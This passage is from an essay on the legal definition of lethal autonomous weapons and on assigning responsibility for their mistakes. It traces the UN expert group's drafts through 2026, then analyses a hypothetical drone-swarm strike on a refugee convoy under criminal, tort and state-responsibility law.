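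Amoroso and Tamburrini are right that a rule can start with control. The reply shows only that applying such a rule requires a description of the machine. That description doesn't need a threshold at which the machine becomes "autonomous", and Sartor and Omicini's dimensions could supply part of it. A treaty that imposes special duties, such as extra testing, on some weapons will still need a definition to identify those weapons.

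### The UN text and the Review Conference

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has led the work. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported the group's provisional wording from November 2024, and the group's *Rolling text* (2025) contains the provisional wording from December 2025. The table shows the main changes, most of which Sari documented.

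| Date | What the system does without human intervention |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Identifies, selects and engages a target, or supports these tasks |
| November 2024 | Identifies and/or selects, and engages a target |
| May 2025 | Selects and engages a target, with identification included in selection |
| December 2025 | Identifies, selects and engages a target, even if people set the target's parameters |
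| June 2026 | The same, except where the attackers determine the specific target or group of targets |
| September 2026 (adopted) | Has the capability to identify, select and engage a target with fatal results |

The dispute over "and" and "or" concerned how many weapons the definition should cover. Some delegations wanted a broad definition to avoid loopholes, while others feared it would cover weapons that armies already use lawfully. Sari proposed returning to "select and engage", reading "select" broadly, and focusing on how the operator and the machine divide the work. This proposal is close to McFarland's position and works better for the missile than a longer list of verbs would.

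The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Sari examined the new wording in the EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts required the weapon and its technological components to be "functionally integrated", whereas the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it, and the choice of launcher may depend on circumstances, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon system. The definition also depends on capability, so it might cover a sensor merely because the sensor could contribute to an attack. Swarms raise a similar problem, because an inspector has to examine the connections as well as the parts.

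Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The ICRC had asked for more, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

The treaty's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Around 100 countries wanted such rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Løvold (2026), writing from the standpoint of a group that campaigns for a treaty, described the last night of bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two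 in the morning, the text on the screen was a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

They have until 2028 to do so. Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explained. For now, the September definition binds no state, and an army that buys a missile like the one above has to classify it under its own national policy.

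## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm

Until states agree on new rules, courts and governments must handle unlawful strikes under existing law. Sartor and Omicini discuss responsibility and liability for such strikes in their chapter, and student notes published by CartaBinaria give more detail. The notes cover a May 2021 lecture in which Sartor used the chapter's account of autonomy. They separate three questions about a harmful strike: which failure caused the harm (functional responsibility), whether a moral agent was at fault for that failure (blameworthiness), and whether that agent should face legal consequences (legal liability). The notes also record a "big problem", which is that nobody can be held morally responsible or legally liable for certain harms, even though investigators might find the faulty component.

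The notes describe legal liability as liability in tort, the branch of law under which victims claim compensation, but they also mention prosecution. The two are better kept separate, because one court can acquit an officer of a crime while another orders someone to pay the victims. States can also be responsible themselves for breaking international law. In a 2022 report on these weapons, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) used state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes as its two central frameworks. SIPRI considered it undisputed that humans must retain responsibility, but found little discussion in the policy debate of how anyone would hold them responsible in practice.

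### A strike on a civilian convoy

Suppose an army wants to stop enemy supplies from moving through a valley at night. A commander sends twelve small armed drones there for two hours to destroy military lorries. Every drone has the same image recogniser, which stopped learning before delivery. Each drone estimates how likely a vehicle is to be military and posts the estimate on a shared map, and coordination software combines the estimates. If the combined estimate exceeds 90 per cent, the nearest drones attack unless an operator vetoes the strike within fifteen seconds.

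Nine lorries enter the valley, carrying families who have fled a town. The lorries' green tarpaulins look like army ones, and six drones each estimate a 60 per cent chance that the column is military. The software starts from even odds and treats the six estimates as independent evidence. Each estimate multiplies the odds by 1.5, which gives about 11 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent. The operator sees only "military column, 92%" and lets the strike go ahead. Over the next minute the drones destroy four lorries and kill thirty-one people.

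Six copies of one recogniser had looked at the same tarpaulins, so their estimates were not independent. No drone was confident enough to attack by itself, and the formula would have worked for six observers who made unrelated mistakes. The error came from the way the builders connected the drones, so an inspector who tested them one at a time would have missed it. Omicini's worry about liability for self-organising systems also led him to suggest studying "distributed autonomy" in weapons.

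Suppose also that the manufacturer had seen the same error in a trial with decoy lorries and left it out of the manual.

| | Knew | Controlled | Could foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | The order, and that such systems sometimes make mistakes | Whether, where and when to launch | Civilians on the road, if headquarters had reports of people fleeing |
| Operator | The 92 per cent, but not the six estimates behind it | The veto, and a button to abort the attack | Little before the first explosion |
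| Programmer | That the formula assumed independent estimates | How the software combined them | That identical drones could share a mistake |
| Manufacturer | The result of the trial | Whether to repair the software or warn the army | The same error in combat |
| State | What its own weapons review had examined | Purchase, testing and rules of use | Whatever a competent test of the whole swarm would have found |

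### The swarm's mistaken belief

It is natural to say that the swarm struck because it believed the lorries were military. In 2009, Sartor defended attributing such mental states to software agents in both contract and tort law, though the agents have no rights or duties of their own. He argued that legislators would otherwise have to remove notions such as intention and mistake from the law, or write a parallel set of rules for machines. He thought the first would clash with people's sense of justice and the second would treat similar situations differently.

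One objection is that a judge has no access to mental states and should stick to behaviour. Sartor replied that judges already infer mental states from behaviour, for example when they treat buying a gun as a clue that someone intended to kill. Investigators might have better evidence about the swarm, because they could read the estimates in its logs.

In a claim for compensation, a court could then ask whether a careful soldier with the same images would have fired and, if not, make the army pay rather than the swarm. But the swarm's belief cannot replace the intention needed to convict a commander who never meant to attack civilians, so Sartor's argument is probably more useful for compensation than for criminal guilt. Multi-level autonomy complicates this because each drone was only 60 per cent sure, and only the swarm as a whole was confident enough to hold the belief.

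### The commander and the operator

A war crime requires an act as well as a guilty state of mind. Some legal scholars accept the behaviour of an AI system as an act in this sense. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, the international lawyer Gaeta (2024) includes a 2020 article by Francesca Lagioia and Sartor among the works that take this view. She rejects it for weapons, and argues that whoever uses an autonomous weapon in an attack performs the act of attacking, even if an algorithm identifies and selects the target or the weapon hits something the user never intended to hit.

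Whether the commander is guilty depends partly on the court. As Gaeta explains, the rules of the International Criminal Court require intent both to launch the attack and to target civilians, but this commander meant to hit military lorries. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard, recklessness about whether the victims were civilians.

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, discusses a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon destroys a school. Coco thinks the general could be guilty as a perpetrator wherever the law requires only recklessness. Our commander would be in much the same position if they had read the trial results and launched anyway, but the manufacturer withheld those results. If the commander merely failed to ask whether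 refugees were using the road, that is negligence. Negligence is generally not enough for a war crime, though many people would still blame the commander morally.

A charge of disproportionate attack does not require intent to attack civilians, but it only applies to an attack on a military target, and there was none in the valley. The ICC's statute also does not include this crime for civil wars.

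The operator had the last chance to prevent the strike. Gaeta describes a comparable case in which an American court convicted a Tesla driver after a 2019 crash near Los Angeles that killed two people. The car was steering itself on Autopilot, but the driver still had a duty to supervise it. A driver can look through the windscreen, though, whereas the operator saw only a number and had fifteen seconds to decide. If the screen had shown six weak estimates from identical cameras, it would have been reasonable to expect the operator to veto the strike.

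The operator's responsibility for deaths after the first explosion is different if the operator saw people running from the lorries with children in their arms and did not press the abort button. Coco considers that a user may commit a crime by omission if the user realises that a system is acting unlawfully, has a duty to stop it and deliberately does nothing.

### The programmer and the manufacturer

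The programmer wrote the formula that turned six guesses into near certainty, but a prosecutor would have trouble charging the programmer with a war crime. A war crime must be linked to an armed conflict, and Gaeta points out that programmers usually work in peacetime, before anyone knows which war the weapon will be used in. She also reports the contrary view of the legal scholar Marta Bo, who argues that programmers partly decide how a weapon will comply with the law and that this control continues after delivery, so they could be responsible for crimes whose risk they could understand and foresee.

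Under Bo's argument, a court could at least examine the programmer's choices. The programmer could have foreseen that identical drones would make the same mistakes. But a poor statistical assumption falls short of recklessness unless someone had told the programmer about the trial results.

The manufacturer knew the most about this danger. Even so, according to Coco, makers of autonomous weapons typically have no duty of care towards the soldiers who use them or the people the weapons may hit. He therefore thinks companies are unlikely to be criminally liable without proof of intentional or reckless programming. Concealing a failed trial could help prove recklessness, but it would not make the company a joint perpetrator with the commander, because that requires a common plan. Here the company wanted a sale and the commander wanted to stop supplies.

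Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) lists immunity for military manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law among the obstacles to compensation. The swarm would make a product claim harder still, since an expert who examined any one drone would find that its recogniser's confidence had been suitably low. The families would have to show a defect in the connections between the drones. Human Rights Watch also considers a no-fault scheme, under which victims receive money without proving who was at fault. That might be the quickest way to help the families, but it would not establish who was to blame.

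### The state

The state is the easiest of the five to connect with the strike. A state is responsible under international law if an act attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Gaeta considers the behaviour of an autonomous weapon used by a state's armed forces "unquestionably" attributable to that state in substance, including engagements that nobody intended. She argues that it would otherwise be nearly impossible to establish that states had broken the law of war.

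The state could still deny that it breached an obligation, arguing that the lorries looked military and that its forces took all feasible precautions. The families' lawyers could answer that the state could have tested the whole swarm against vehicles with similar tarpaulins. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* also covers wrongs before deployment, when a state fails to ensure that a system it develops or acquires complies with international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the states that have joined it to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewing drones individually would be a poor way to determine this for a swarm.

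Gaeta suggests that this review might also be a duty of the individuals who develop or buy the weapon, so that a serious failure could lead to criminal charges. She acknowledges that the idea needs more work.

The state's position would be much worse after a second strike. Gaeta cites the analyst Paul Scharre's warning that a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to exist in every identical one. Once the army knows why the people in the first convoy died, anyone who launches another swarm with the same software can no longer claim to be surprised if it happens again.

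### Sparrow's dilemma

In the original version of the convoy, with the trial results hidden, nobody in the army clearly committed a crime. Sparrow thought cases like this count against the weapons themselves. In a passage quoted in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher 2017), he argued that greater autonomy makes it harder to hold designers and commanders properly responsible, and that the machine cannot be punished. If an army insisted on blaming the officer, the officer would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Using the weapon is therefore unfair either to the officer or to the people it might kill.

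This argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on anyone behaving badly. Even if the engineers and the commander all did their jobs carefully, the weapon could still kill a family without anyone being answerable, so more training for soldiers would not remove the problem.

The philosopher Himmelreich grants, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control and that a responsibility gap would be a problem, but argues that commanders do have enough control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. In our case, the commander decided whether to strike at all that night and could have chosen a road without refugees. A paper from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, HCSS (2025), likewise holds that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons creates no gap in moral responsibility, even if it creates one in law.

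However, a commander who controls the launch does not fully control which lorry is hit. Controlling the launch makes the commander answerable for taking a risk, and the degree of blame depends on how large and visible that risk was. If the commander had checked the road, read an honest test report and found the danger tiny, blaming the commander for thirty-one deaths would seem harsh.

Sparrow's argument applies less strongly to this swarm than to one that keeps learning. The recogniser was fixed and the formula was written down, so investigators can trace the error to decisions by particular people. If the swarm had spent several weeks revising how it combined estimates, the case would be much closer to the one he feared. Adaptiveness matters more here than independence, because a weapon can operate alone for a long time and still do only what its testers expected.

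### Jain's overlapping chains of responsibility

Neha Jain, a law professor, offered a different answer in the book edited by Bhuta and colleagues. She accepted that no single account of responsibility covers programmers, sellers, commanders and politicians, because they do such different things. But she thought their actions might form "a web of overlapping chains of responsibility", some criminal and some civil.

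Danaher explains the legal doctrines Jain examined. Under innocent agency, a person who uses someone unwitting to commit a crime is guilty of it. If Grace tells her ten-year-old son to put "sugar" in his father's tea, and the sugar contains poison, Grace is the murderer. A commander who used a robot in the same way could also be guilty. Coco points out that an AI system is not a person through whom someone can act, so he would treat the commander as having committed the crime personally with a weapon.

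Innocent agency covers only commanders who intended the crime or knew it would happen. Under the broader doctrine of command responsibility, a military superior with effective control over subordinates can be liable for failing to prevent or punish their crimes if the superior knew or should have known about them. If a robot took the subordinate's place, this doctrine might cover a commander who ignored reports of refugees.

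It works less well for what Jain calls emergent autonomy, where a robot's behaviour depends on unpredictable sensor data and on probabilistic reasoning that it uses to learn and correct errors. Danaher notes that what a commander should have known about behaviour nobody had seen before depends heavily on how one describes the risk. Every commander can foresee that a weapon may kill civilians by mistake, but hardly any could foresee that twelve drones would count one mistake six times. A court that requires only general foresight will convict far more commanders, and Danaher worries that this could deter armies from using weapons that might have benefits.

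Strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, would close more of the gap. Coco discusses Christine Carpenter's proposal to apply it to "ultrahazardous" attacks that use AI, and recognises that this would depart significantly from the traditional principles of international criminal law. Strict liability seems a reasonable basis for making a state or company pay, but imprisoning a commander on that basis would be unfair in the way Sparrow objected to.

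Jain's web works fairly well for the convoy. The manufacturer's silence and the state's poor testing could each support a claim, and an operator who watched the later explosions might face prosecution, so nobody has to bear all the responsibility. But a web can also let everyone blame someone else, which Coco calls the problem of many hands. The commander trusted the manual, the programmer trusted the testers, and the testers had only tested single drones.

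### Does the gap matter?

Other writers doubt that the gap is as serious as Sparrow supposed. The philosophers Lauwaert and Oimann argue in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* that using autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller has argued that critics overstate the accountability gap.

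Student notes titled *Lesson_12_Intelligent_Weapons* attribute a similar opinion to Sartor. According to the notes, he acknowledged that it is difficult to identify anyone who is clearly responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, but said that soldiers have rarely had to answer for their actions in war. He therefore considered the liability gap less important than respecting humanitarian law and preventing an arms race, and he thought humans should make the final decision to kill.

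This position draws much of its appeal from a comparison with human pilots. If a pilot had bombed the same convoy after an honest mistake about the tarpaulins, probably no one would have been convicted, and few people would conclude that armies must give up pilots. If swarms made such mistakes half as often, more civilians would die if armies refused to use them because no one could be held responsible for their mistakes.

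But armies' failure to punish their own soldiers may only show that they enforce the law badly. A court can at least ask the pilot what they could see from the cockpit and why they dropped the bomb. With the swarm, the answer is spread across a manual, a formula and a test report, and the people who hold these documents may have reasons to keep quiet. Expecting to be held responsible also affects what people do beforehand. A manufacturer that expects to pay for a hidden defect has a reason to disclose it, which could save more lives than a trial afterwards. The number of civilians killed therefore cannot be entirely separated from the question of who will be held responsible for their deaths.

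The 2021 student notes from CartaBinaria report that Sartor thought a general ban on AI-based weapons unrealistic, while another set, *Lesson_12_Intelligent_Weapons*, ends by calling for a ban on autonomous weapons and an international treaty. These positions may be compatible if he wanted to allow military AI in general but forbid machines from making the final decision to kill. In the valley, though, that rule would have replaced the operator's veto with an approval button, and an operator who saw only "military column, 92%" would very likely have pressed it.
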